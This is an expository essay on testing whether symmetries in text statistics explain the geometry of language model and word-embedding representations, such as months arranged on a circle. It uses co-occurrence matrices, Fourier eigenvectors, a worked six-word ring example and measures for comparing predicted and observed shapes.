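# Testing symmetry explanations of neural network representations by changing the structure of the data

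## What a symmetry explanation claims and how changing the data tests it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. To make a prediction, it turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's representation. Each list gives the position of a point in a space, so a set of words corresponds to a set of points. Representation geometry is the arrangement of these points, including their distances, angles and overall shape.

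Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the twelve months as a circle in calendar order, with December next to January, and the seven weekdays as another circle. Both circles also appear in Meta's Llama 3 8B when it does calendar arithmetic such as "Four months from January is". The models learned these circles from text, and one proposed explanation is that the circles reproduce a symmetry in the text.

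### From word counts to vectors

Each representation in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in several of these experiments, has 2,304 numbers, which is too many dimensions to plot directly. The usual solution is principal component analysis (PCA). As Dyer and Kording (2023) describe in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions gives a flat picture but leaves out the variation in all the others.

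The Gram matrix avoids that loss. It contains the inner product of every pair of vectors, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. Every distance and angle in the set can be calculated from these entries. When the months lie in order on a circle, the matrix has large entries along and near the diagonal, which pair each month with itself and its neighbours, and in the two corners that pair December with January.

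The text side needs a table too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often pairs of words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so they compared each pair with chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

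Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. An entry of this co-occurrence matrix is 0 when the two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. A pair that appears together three times as often as chance has an entry of 1, and a pair that never appears together has an entry of −2, the minimum.

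Word-embedding models such as word2vec, simple ancestors of today's language models, give each word one fixed vector and learn these vectors only from word co-occurrence. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg connected this training to factorizing a co-occurrence table, work that *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats as foundational. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec in closed form, so the final vectors can be calculated from the corpus statistics alone.

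Training brings the inner product of two word vectors as close as it can to that pair's entry in the co-occurrence matrix. Given enough dimensions, the Gram matrix of the vectors is then roughly a copy of the co-occurrence matrix. Given fewer, the vectors keep only the matrix's strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors). Other regularities also seem to appear in those patterns. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, report that the arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" already shows up in the leading eigenvectors.

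Unlike a word-embedding model, a language model learns by predicting the next token from everything before it, so it can learn more than pair counts. It also computes a new representation of a word in each context, layer by layer. For example, a word-embedding model has a single vector for "May" the month and "may" the verb. That vector lies so far off the ring formed by the other months that Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes clear that the month is meant, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

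### The chain of three links

The symmetry explanation combines a claim about text, a claim about learning and a piece of mathematics. These are worth separating because they are supported in very different ways.

The data link is the claim that the text has the symmetry. For the months this is translation symmetry, which means that how much more often than chance two months appear together depends only on the gap between them. January and February, for example, should have the same value as November and December. The kernel is the function that describes how this value falls off with the gap. Real text has this symmetry only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested it on a 17-million-token extract of Wikipedia by replacing the separate values for all pairs of months with one average per gap. The averages accounted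 for 87% of the variation among the pairs, which is a good fit.

The learning link comes next. It is the claim that training encodes the statistics in the vectors. A derivation supports this claim for word embeddings. For language models, the claim assumes that pair statistics still dominate in a much richer system, and Storan and colleagues concede that applying their theorems to a language model's internal activations "rests on an empirical premise". The assumption has some support. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models learn pairwise correlations before more complicated ones, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* develops an account of next-token training in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

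If the co-occurrence matrix has the symmetry of a ring, its principal components are provably sine and cosine waves around that ring, known as Fourier modes. Plotting a sine against its matching cosine gives a circle. Twelve months on a circle should sit 30° apart, and in the word embeddings of Storan and colleagues the median step is 31°. A further pair of components should go round twice as fast, at 60° per month, and the median there is 66°. Across those four components, the average cosine similarity between the months' actual and predicted positions is 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and shuffled month labels give 0.35.

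Karkada and colleagues compare the theoretical plots and Gram matrices with those from word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B. They look alike for both the months and the years from 1700 to 2020. Because the years form a line with two ends rather than a ring like the months, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

### Why a matching picture is weak evidence

Symmetric text is associated with a circle in the network's representations, with angles close to those predicted. But several other factors could also produce a circle or prevent one from appearing.

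Whether cyclic data produces a circle also depends on the network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with twelve features whose correlations were cyclic, like those of the months, and trained small autoencoders on it. An autoencoder squeezes its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. With fewer than six numbers in the middle, the non-linear version arranged the twelve features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and as the count reached twelve, it placed them at right angles to one another. The data had the same cyclic structure every time. Twelve equally long vectors at right angles are all the same distance apart, and those distances stay the same however the features are reordered, so this arrangement keeps the ring's symmetry without being a circle.

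Task demands can also produce these shapes without word statistics. Networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) form circular representations even though their training data contain no correlations between the numbers, as Prieto and colleagues point out. The same team trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once, and found a map of the country in its representations. A linear readout predicted the coordinates of cities that were not used to fit it, with an R² of 0.98. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) traces a closed helix in such arithmetic networks to the rules of arithmetic that allow sums to be reordered and regrouped.

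Models may represent the months as a circle because a circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. In tests by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gets 143 of 144 such sums right. GPT-2 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has the circle but gets only 10 of the 144 right. Still, the task in the prompt clearly affects the shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven candidate shapes for calendar dates in three language models. When the prompt asked who did something first, a circle fitted best in all three. When it asked who was born in a given season, separate clusters fitted best, though the models and their training text were the same.

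The plotting method, PCA, also tends to produce waves. Dyer and Kording, commenting on work by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, explain that signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or shifted copies of one another, yield oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. The waves don't require learning either. Su-Chan Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, worked without a neural network and related the principal components of translation-invariant physical systems to Fourier analysis.

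According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), such "phantom oscillations" typically have a different frequency in each component, with the slow waves explaining the most variance. The symmetry theory predicts a very similar pattern for the years, so the two are hard to tell apart. The evidence for the months is stronger, because a ring should produce waves in pairs of equal frequency, and Storan and colleagues do find approximate pairs. Even so, a rough circle doesn't require exact symmetry, since similarities that fade with distance at a somewhat uneven rate would look much the same. The choice of axes also leaves some freedom. Engels and colleagues plotted the components that showed the ring most clearly, usually the second and third, because the first mostly tracked intensity.

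One observation is stronger evidence than a match between the predicted and observed geometry alone. In the Wikipedia embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, the curve of the years has kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry also fails. Articles about the wars mention those years so often that co-occurrence there no longer depends only on the gap between years. But the researchers didn't control this change, which altered the frequency, subject matter and neighboring words of those years all at once.

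### What a deliberate change adds

An experimenter can change only the structure of the data, such as which items are neighbours or whether the arrangement closes into a ring, while keeping the network, vocabulary and plotting method the same. The experimenter must use the theory to predict the new shape beforehand. If the original circle still appears, the changed statistics were not responsible for it. If the predicted shape appears, the network's design and the plotting method cannot explain the difference, since neither changed. The experimenter can then rule out further alternatives by finding which parts of the network carried the new structure into the representations.

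Task demands are harder to rule out. Changing which words appear near each other effectively gives a model that predicts the next word a new task, so the statistics and the task demands tend to change together unless the experiment is designed to vary them separately.

Interventions on a model's internal representations test how their geometry affects its behaviour, which is a different question from where the geometry came from. Engels and colleagues moved a month or weekday to another position on its circle partway through Llama's and Mistral's computation, and the answers to the calendar sums shifted accordingly, which is strong evidence that the circle is more than a plotting artefact. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that pushing representations along their natural curve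 produces natural-looking behaviour, while pushing them in a straight line passes through regions the model doesn't normally use and gives unnatural outputs. Both experiments study the effects of a geometry that already exists, so learning where it came from requires intervening on the data.

There are three places to do that, and each gives up something.

The easiest place to change the data's structure is the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a hidden grid or ring, generated long sequences of words by moving between neighbours, and fed these to Llama 3.1 8B. This method works on a full-sized language model without retraining it. Because the weights never change, the structure must enter the representations through the computation the model performs as it reads. The experiment therefore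 doesn't test the learning link of the original explanation, which concerns training. The associations the model had already learned for these words also remain, and may compete with the new structure.

Editing a natural training corpus is the closest test of the original claim, which is about ordinary text. Karkada and colleagues took Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics for 25,000 words and set the value for every pair of months to exactly what chance would give, leaving the other entries unchanged. This approach is difficult because the months are also correlated with other words in real text. "Ski" tends to appear near December and "beach" near August, and editing only the month pairs leaves those correlations in place. The experiment also used word embeddings, which are far easier to retrain than a language model.

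With an artificial training set, the experimenter chooses every correlation, as Prieto and colleagues did with their twelve features on a ring. The network has no earlier training that could affect the result, and the data contains no other words that could indirectly teach it the calendar. However, the networks are tiny, and we would have to assume that the results also hold for models of natural language.

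If the geometry changes as predicted, the result can be read in two ways. On the causal reading, the symmetry of the data is a cause of the geometry, because changing the one changes the other. Karkada and colleagues use language that fits this reading when they write that translation symmetry "drives the formation of representational manifolds". On the constraint reading, the symmetry explains the geometry through a mathematical necessity that no intervention could change. An experimenter can replace one co-occurrence matrix with another, but every matrix with the full symmetry of a ring can be described in terms of waves. The wording of Storan and colleagues fits this second reading when they write that the symmetry of chord statistics in Bach's chorales "forces" the geometry of the chord embeddings.

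## Working out what should change

To test the symmetry explanation, the experimenter needs to predict what should replace the circle, because almost any damage to the data could make a circle disappear. Karkada and colleagues provide a way to calculate this. The experimenter writes down the co-occurrence matrix that the changed data would have, finds its eigenvectors, and reads off the position of every word.

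Multiplying a matrix by one of its eigenvectors, here a list with one number per word, gives back the same list scaled by a constant, the eigenvalue. In the approximate solution of word2vec that the theory builds on, each principal component of the word vectors is one eigenvector of the co-occurrence matrix $M$:

$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

Here $W_{i\mu}$ is the coordinate of word $i$ along component $\mu$, $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is that word's entry in the eigenvector, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. The words spread more widely along components with larger eigenvalues, so a plot of the top two components shows the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

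If the vectors have enough dimensions, the months' arrangement depends only on the twelve-by-twelve block of $M$ for the month words. The experimenter first centres this block, which means subtracting the months' average vector from each month's vector so that only the differences between months remain.

### Why symmetry gives waves

Under translation symmetry, each entry of $M$ equals $C(d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two words and $C$ is the kernel. On a ring of $n$ words, this makes $M$ circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place.

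Now take a cosine wave that goes round the ring $k$ times, with the value $\cos(\theta j)$ at word $j$, where $\theta = 2\pi k/n$. Multiplying by the matrix replaces the value at each word with a weighted sum of the values at all the words. The words $d$ steps ahead and $d$ steps behind have the same weight, $C(d)$, and their values add up neatly:

$$\cos\theta(j+d) + \cos\theta(j-d) = 2\cos(\theta d)\cos(\theta j)$$

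Every such pair contributes a multiple of $\cos(\theta j)$, the value the wave already had at word $j$. The whole wave therefore comes back unchanged except for its size, which makes it an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} C(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{n}\right)$$

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Together the two waves place the words on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/n}$, with $360k/n$ degrees between one word and the next. Two waves are unpaired. One is the constant wave ($k=0$), which centring removes without affecting the others, as Storan and colleagues prove. The other exists only when $n$ is even, and alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ round the ring.

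The argument holds however the kernel falls off with distance, because that falloff affects only the eigenvalues, which determine how prominent each wave is.

### How strong each wave is

In the Wikipedia counts of Karkada and colleagues, the months' co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially. They give the year a length of 2, running from −1 to 1, and write the kernel as

$$C(\Delta x) = \sum_{m} e^{-|\Delta x + 2m|/\sigma}$$

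where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower decline. The sum is there because a mention of April near January may refer to the January just past or to the one to come. When there are many words on the ring, the wave that goes round $k$ times has the amplitude

$$a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}}$$

This shrinks as $k$ grows, so the wave that completes one cycle is the largest, and the first two components trace a circle. The wave that completes two cycles comes next, with at least half that amplitude. Adding it as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle shape, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

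The years need a different calculation. Their matrix still depends only on the gap between two years, but the first and last years have neighbours on one side only, so the pairing of words ahead and behind breaks down. For an exponential kernel, Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, treating the years as a continuous line. The components are again sines and cosines, but their frequencies $k_n$ satisfy

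$$k_n = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(n+1)\pi}{2} - \arctan(\sigma k_n) & n \text{ odd} \\[2ex] \dfrac{n\pi}{2} + \arctan\!\left(\dfrac{k_n}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k_n^2}\right) & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

The amplitude formula stays the same with $k_n$ in place of $\pi k$. Since $k_n$ appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. With $\sigma = 1$, the first two frequencies are about 2.03 and 3.29, or 0.65 and 1.05 full cycles between the first year and the last, so they no longer form a pair. The first component runs roughly from early to late, the second separates the middle from the two ends, and plotting one against the other gives an arch. Later components add faster oscillations.

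Statisticians knew about this arch long before language models existed. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) found it in the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives and explained it with an exponential kernel. We should therefore expect an arch whenever similarity decreases with distance along a line, whether or not a neural network is involved.

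Ripples can also come from representing a smooth pattern in too few dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, uses the same link between circulant matrices and waves. Dropping the weakest waves makes the similarity between two counts rise and fall as the distance between them grows, an effect known as ringing.

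### How well the theory fits

The exponential kernel closely matches the months' co-occurrences except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. This mismatch matters little, because adding a constant to the diagonal shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount and doesn't change the eigenvectors.

The theory also gets the overall size of the arrangement wrong. It assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of them are negative for Wikipedia text. The word vectors are constructed as if these were positive, whereas Karkada and colleagues fitted their kernel to the original matrix. The theory still gets the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right.

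To get more points on the ring, the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates trace closed loops of the predicted shape. The theory also predicts that when a linear readout recovers a year from the top $r$ components, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/r$. Readouts fitted to 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 follow that trend when $r$ is below 60.

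The match for US states is looser. The states don't lie on a regular grid, so the researchers had to find the eigenvectors numerically, and they chose the kernel's two parameters by eye. The leading patterns vary slowly across the map, as expected, and they report that these barely depend on the parameter values.

How much these matches prove depends on where the vectors came from. Karkada and colleagues built the co-occurrence matrix and calculated its eigenvectors directly instead of training word embeddings by running word2vec over the text. Storan and colleagues did the same. The agreement with the theory therefore shows that Wikipedia is close enough to symmetric for the waves to appear, but not that training would find them. Gemma 2 2B is a harder test because its representations came from training.

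Gemma's Gram matrix also has bright stripes away from the diagonal, which the theory doesn't cover and co-occurrence between years doesn't explain. The stripes appear because Gemma splits years into single digits, which gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar representations.

### A ring of six words

A small example shows what the theory predicts for different changes. Take six words, A to F, arranged in a ring. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to the other three. The eigenvalue formula becomes

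$$\lambda_k = 1 + \cos(60^\circ k)$$

The constant wave has an eigenvalue of 2, and centring removes it. The two waves that complete one cycle have eigenvalues of 1.5, the two that complete two cycles have eigenvalues of 0.5, and the alternating wave has an eigenvalue of 0. The top two components tie at 1.5, so the words form a regular hexagon with a radius of 0.71.

Even here the flat picture is slightly misleading. The hexagon puts A further from D, which is directly opposite, than from C, although A has a similarity of 0 to both. The two weaker waves form a second plane, where A and D coincide but A and C lie apart. This offsets the difference, so A is equally far from C and D in the full space.

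The table gives the predictions for four changes to this ring.

| Change | Ring symmetry | Neighbour structure | Two largest eigenvalues | Predicted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | Ring | 1.50, 1.50 | Regular hexagon |
| Shuffle the words | Exact, in the new order | Ring with new neighbours | 1.50, 1.50 | Same hexagon, new order |
| Raise second neighbours from 0 to 0.2 | Exact | Ring with extra, weaker links | 1.30, 1.30 | Slightly smaller hexagon, same order |
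| Halve the link between F and A | Broken | Same ring | 1.55, 1.38 | Lopsided loop |
| Cut the link between F and A | Broken | Line from A to F | 1.62, 1.27 | Open arch |

Suppose the shuffle exchanges B and E. The theory predicts a hexagon in the order A, E, C, D, B, F. The eigenvalues don't change, so an experimenter has to check the position of each word to see the effect of the shuffle. A general tendency to produce circles couldn't explain the new order.

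But some shuffles are useless because they leave all the similarities unchanged. Moving every word one place round the ring does this, by the definition of the symmetry, and so does reversing the order. Of the 720 ways to arrange six words, 12 give the original table of similarities.

Adding the weaker links between second neighbours is a useful control. It changes the data, but under the theory the words should keep their order and the hexagon's radius should shrink only from 0.71 to 0.66. If the words no longer formed a ring, something other than the symmetry and the kernel would have to be affecting the representation.

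In the original hexagon, the top two principal components explain equal variance, so any pair of perpendicular axes in its plane would serve equally well. Halving or cutting the link between A and F breaks this tie. The first component then runs across that link, with A on one side and F on the other. In the plot, the distance between A and F increases from 0.71 in the original hexagon to 0.87 when the link is halved and 1.06 when it is cut.

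The size of the gap between the two leading eigenvalues doesn't show whether a ring has opened. In the Wikipedia extract that Storan and colleagues used, the months' two leading eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59. Relative to their size, they are further apart than those of the cut ring, yet the months still close into a circle.

### Separating symmetry from neighbour structure

Cutting a link is the most dramatic change in the table and the hardest to interpret, because it both breaks the symmetry and turns the ring into a line. The arch could be due to either. Halving the link breaks the symmetry but leaves every word with the same neighbours. The theory then predicts a lopsided loop, so a rough circle depends more on a closed chain of neighbours than on exact symmetry. The exact tie and the even spacing do depend on the symmetry.

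An experimenter can also keep the symmetry but change which words are similar. For example, the similarity could be 0 between neighbours and 0.5 between second neighbours. Moving every word one place still leaves the table unchanged, but the words now fall into two unconnected triangles, A-C-E and B-D-F. The alternating wave has the largest eigenvalue, 2, and the other four waves have 0.5 each. The first component therefore puts one triangle at one end and the other at the opposite end, so the six words don't form a circle even though the symmetry is exact.

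This happens because the symmetry fixes which waves are available, while the kernel determines which one leads. In a real example, Storan and colleagues counted how often pairs of the 24 major and minor chords appear within three chords of each other in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same number of semitones leaves the counts roughly unchanged, so the twelve major chords have the same kind of symmetry as the twelve months. The wave that goes round five times leads. Each semitone therefore moves a chord 150° round the circle, and a fifth, which is seven semitones, brings it to 30° from where it started. Chords a fifth apart end up side by side, in the "circle of fifths" that music students learn. If the wave that goes round once had led, C major would sit next to C sharp major instead. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions is 0.98.

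Finally, suppose every pair of words has a similarity of 0.5. The six words are then equally far apart. The five remaining eigenvalues are all 0.5, so PCA cannot rank their directions, and any order visible in the plot would be arbitrary. This table is more symmetric than the ring, since every shuffle of the words leaves it unchanged, but it gives them no order.

The predictions also assume that the system keeps the strongest components and drops the rest. Prieto and colleagues found that linear and non-linear autoencoders produced similar Gram matrices when the middle layer had two or three units, but different ones when it had more. This held whether the data's correlations followed a ring, a figure of eight or a sphere. Experimenters using a non-linear network therefore need to consider the size of its middle layer before relying on a prediction from the eigenvectors.

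### What has to stay the same

Changing one number in a table is easy, but changing text usually alters other things too, most obviously word frequency. On a ring of six words, a random walk like the one used to generate Park and colleagues' prompts visits each word equally often, about 17% of the time. If one link is cut, the two end words each get 10% of the visits over a long walk, and the other four each get 20%. If an experimenter then found an arch, either the new structure or the new frequencies could have caused it. Letting the walk sometimes stay put at either end can even out the visits, but it also makes the end words appear next to themselves.

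How often a token appears can affect its representation even when co-occurrence carries no information. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. These representations contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number was overall. The surrounding text then gave no information about which number would appear, so a theory based only on co-occurrence would predict no particular arrangement. The waves still appeared, because the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text repeat with the same periods.

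Despite these waves, a linear readout did no better than chance at recovering a number's last digit after the random replacement, though it did well on a model trained on the original text. A peak at the predicted frequency is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter has held word frequencies fixed.

Holding frequencies fixed also forces other co-occurrences to change. Karkada and colleagues define a word's frequency as the sum of its co-occurrence probabilities with every word. If A appears less often with F but just as often overall, it has to appear more often with something else. The experimenter can spread this difference across a vocabulary of 25,000 words so that it hardly matters, but with only six words it necessarily alters the other links.

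The task and the way the input is split into tokens also have to stay the same. Fu and colleagues trained models to add six-digit numbers written in different bases. A linear readout could recover the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 or 15 in base 15, but it stayed at chance in base 16. Models that added numbers long enough to be split into several tokens learned the same waves each time, but when each number fit in one token, the waves varied with the training method and the random starting point.

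### "May" and the war years

Ordinary text breaks the symmetry in a few places, and these exceptions are unplanned tests of the theory. For example, the word "may" is mostly a verb. It appears 19,115 times in the Wikipedia extract of Storan and colleagues, about six times as often as a typical month. The co-occurrence formula compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance, and the verb uses inflate the chance rate for May about sixfold. If May and another month really appeared together 12 times as often as chance, the formula would give a ratio of only about 2, and the pair's entry would drop from 1.69 to 0.67. May's links to all the other months weaken in this way, while the links among the other eleven don't change.

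Storan and colleagues then filtered out most of the verbs. They kept "may" only when it was next to another month, came straight after a number or had two numbers straight after it. This left 3,129 uses, similar to the counts for the other months. The filter in effect repaired the symmetry, and the average cosine similarity between the months' predicted and actual positions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. However, they calculated these vectors from the table, so the result is not evidence about training.

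When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B each month's name on its own, May stayed out of place in every layer, but the distortion faded when the name followed "The month of the year is". The training text and weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the context. Any prediction for a language model therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the training statistics.

The curve of the years has kinks at the two world wars, which are a more local exception. The curve keeps its overall shape, much as the loop does when one link is halved. But the researchers calculated these word embeddings from the co-occurrence table, so an irregularity in the table was bound to show up in the curve. Kinks at the same years in a trained language model would be better evidence.

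Years also seem to be spaced unevenly in some language models. According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 small appears to place the years of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, with recent years further apart. *The Other Mind* (2025) looked at neurons in ten open models that respond especially to years. To varying degrees, their activity depended on the logarithm of a year's distance from 2025, a reference point the researchers chose.

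This uneven spacing conflicts with exact translation symmetry, but it may still be consistent with the idea that geometry follows co-occurrence. The theory predicts uneven spacing if co-occurrence in the training text also falls off faster between recent years, but if it falls off at the same rate for all years, the spacing must have another source. Measuring the co-occurrence kernel separately for early and late years in a model's own training data would distinguish these cases.

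## Measuring whether the geometry followed

If the circle remains in the representations after the data is edited, either the theory is wrong or the edit hardly changed the data's statistics. The experimenter therefore has to measure those statistics before measuring the representations.

### Checking that the data changed

The averaging that Storan and colleagues used to check the months works for any co-occurrence table. Its score is

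$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(M_{ij}-\bar M_{d(i,j)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\left(M_{ij}-\bar M\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar M_{d(i,j)}$ is the average over all pairs the same distance apart as $i$ and $j$, and $\bar M$ is the average over all pairs. A score of 1 means that distance alone determines the statistic.

The score can stay high after an important change. In the six-word ring of the previous section, halving the link between F and A lowers the score from 1 to 0.94. Cutting the link turns the ring into a line, but the score falls only to 0.75 because the other five links still match one another. The experimenter therefore also needs to look at individual pairs. The score also depends on the assumed order. After B and E swap places, the table's score is 0.26 in the old order and 1 in the new one.

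A looser symmetry always fits at least as well as a stricter one, so a comparison between them has to account for the number of free values. For the Bach chords, a model with transposition alone has 26 free values and an $R^2$ of 0.830. Adding inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords, leaves 19 free values and an $R^2$ of 0.822. The stricter symmetry fits almost as well with seven fewer free values, which is good evidence for it. Storan and colleagues also shuffled the chord names 2,000 times, and no shuffle gave an $R^2$ close to 0.822.

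Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, test for symmetry with a classifier instead of a table of statistics. They split a dataset in half at random and apply a random transformation, such as a rotation, to each item in one half. Then they train a small neural network to tell the halves apart and test it on new items. If the data are symmetric, the network can't do better than 50%. If every item comes in one fixed orientation, accuracy can approach 100%. If there are only finitely many transformations, $|G|$ in total, the highest possible accuracy is $1-1/(2|G|)$, because one of them leaves the item unchanged.

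For quarter turns of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, the network reached 86.9% accuracy out of a possible 87.5%, as expected, since people write digits upright. But it also reached 98.3% on QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules whose orientation has no chemical meaning, probably because CORINA, the program that generated the molecules' shapes, can align them by default. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated all the molecules at random, accuracy fell to 50.0%, as it should. The example closest to language is a set of crystals written out as text, where the order of the atoms should be arbitrary. A classifier distinguished the original order from a shuffled one 95% of the time.

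Symmetry can nearly hold for the parts of an item and fail for the whole. On small fragments of the QM9 molecules, the classifier's accuracy was only 65.9%. The same problem would arise with months. Suppose an experimenter took passages of ordinary text, moved every month in half of them forward by a random amount, and trained a classifier to spot the altered half. Even if the pairs of months were perfectly symmetric, the classifier would probably succeed, because "ski" would appear near August. To test only the symmetry that the theory needs, the experimenter would have to reduce each passage to its month names. An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove symmetry, since the classifier may be too weak or have too few examples.

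The training data of a large model are often unavailable. Storan and colleagues therefore used activations instead of text statistics to study Mistral Large 2, which represents 188 stars and constellations roughly on a sphere. They tested whether the inner products of the activations depend only on the angle between two objects in the sky. Averages over 10° bins gave an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.002 when the objects were shuffled. This is good evidence about the geometry, but it isn't an independent check on the data, because it comes from the same activations as the geometry.

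They also looked for the symmetry in 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose co-occurrences correlated with true sky positions at $p<0.05$. At that threshold, about one of the 24 would pass by chance. Because they chose books whose co-occurrences already matched the sky, a match between those books' embeddings and the sky is also less impressive.

### One point for each word

The experimenter has to combine a language model's many representations of a word into one. Park and colleagues average a word's activations at a given layer over a window of the latest 50 tokens in the prompt. They run one prompt starting at each word in the graph, so that every word occurs at least once in the window.

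The average can be misleading. If the model represents B one way after A and another way after C, the average lies between the two, perhaps where no actual activation does. Averaging can also create neighbour structure. If each activation contains a trace of the preceding token, B's average is its own vector plus a blend of A's and C's. This brings neighbours closer together even though the model has only copied the previous word. The tracing experiments discussed later address this possibility.

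Overlapping windows cause a milder problem. Two 50-token windows that start one token apart share 49 tokens, so a plot of a word's average activation against prompt length tends to look smooth even if the individual activations change abruptly.

### Energy, distances and predicted shapes

Dirichlet energy is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{i\sim j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

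Here $h_i$ is the representation of word $i$, and $i\sim j$ means that words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours. The energy is low when neighbours lie close together, but it is also zero when all the words collapse to one point. Halving every distance cuts the energy to a quarter without changing the shape. Park and colleagues rule out a complete collapse, because their plots show separate words and the model predicts neighbours correctly, but both would also be true after a partial shrinkage.

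They therefore also standardise the representations, centring them and dividing by their standard deviation, so that a collapse can no longer give low energy. The results look similar but noisier, especially for rings, because standardising can amplify noise. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) instead divide the energy by the total squared distance between all pairs.

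For example, in a regular hexagon with a radius of 1, the six pairs of neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1, the six pairs two steps apart are at 3, and the three opposite pairs are at 4. The total is 6 + 18 + 12 = 36. Neighbours contribute 6 of this, so the normalised energy is 6/36, or about 0.17. If we placed the words on the hexagon at random, we would expect 0.40, since 6 of the 15 pairs are neighbours.

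Lepori and colleagues also correlate the distance between each pair of representations with the distance between the same two words on the graph. For the hexagon, the straight-line distances are 1, 1.73 and 2, and the matching graph distances are 1, 2 and 3 steps around the ring. The correlation is 0.96 rather than 1 because the straight line across a ring is shorter than the path around it. A perfect four-by-four grid also gives 0.96 when graph distance counts steps along rows and columns.

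Procrustes error compares the whole arrangement with a predicted shape. Centre both sets of points and scale them to the same total size, then rotate, reflect and rescale the measured set $Y$ to fit the prediction $X$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{s,\,Q}\ \lVert X-sYQ\rVert^2$$

Here $Q$ is the rotation or reflection and $s$ is the scale. If the total size is 1, the error is between 0 and 1, where 0 is a perfect match.

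The table shows these measures for several arrangements of six words. The graph is always the ring from A to F, and the predicted shape is the flat hexagon.

| Arrangement | Normalised energy | Distance correlation | Procrustes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hexagon | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0 |
| The previous section's ring in all its dimensions | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Hexagon flattened onto the line through A and D | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
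| A, B, C at one point and D, E, F at another | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hexagon with B and E exchanged | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| All six words equally far apart | 0.40 | Undefined | 0.60 |

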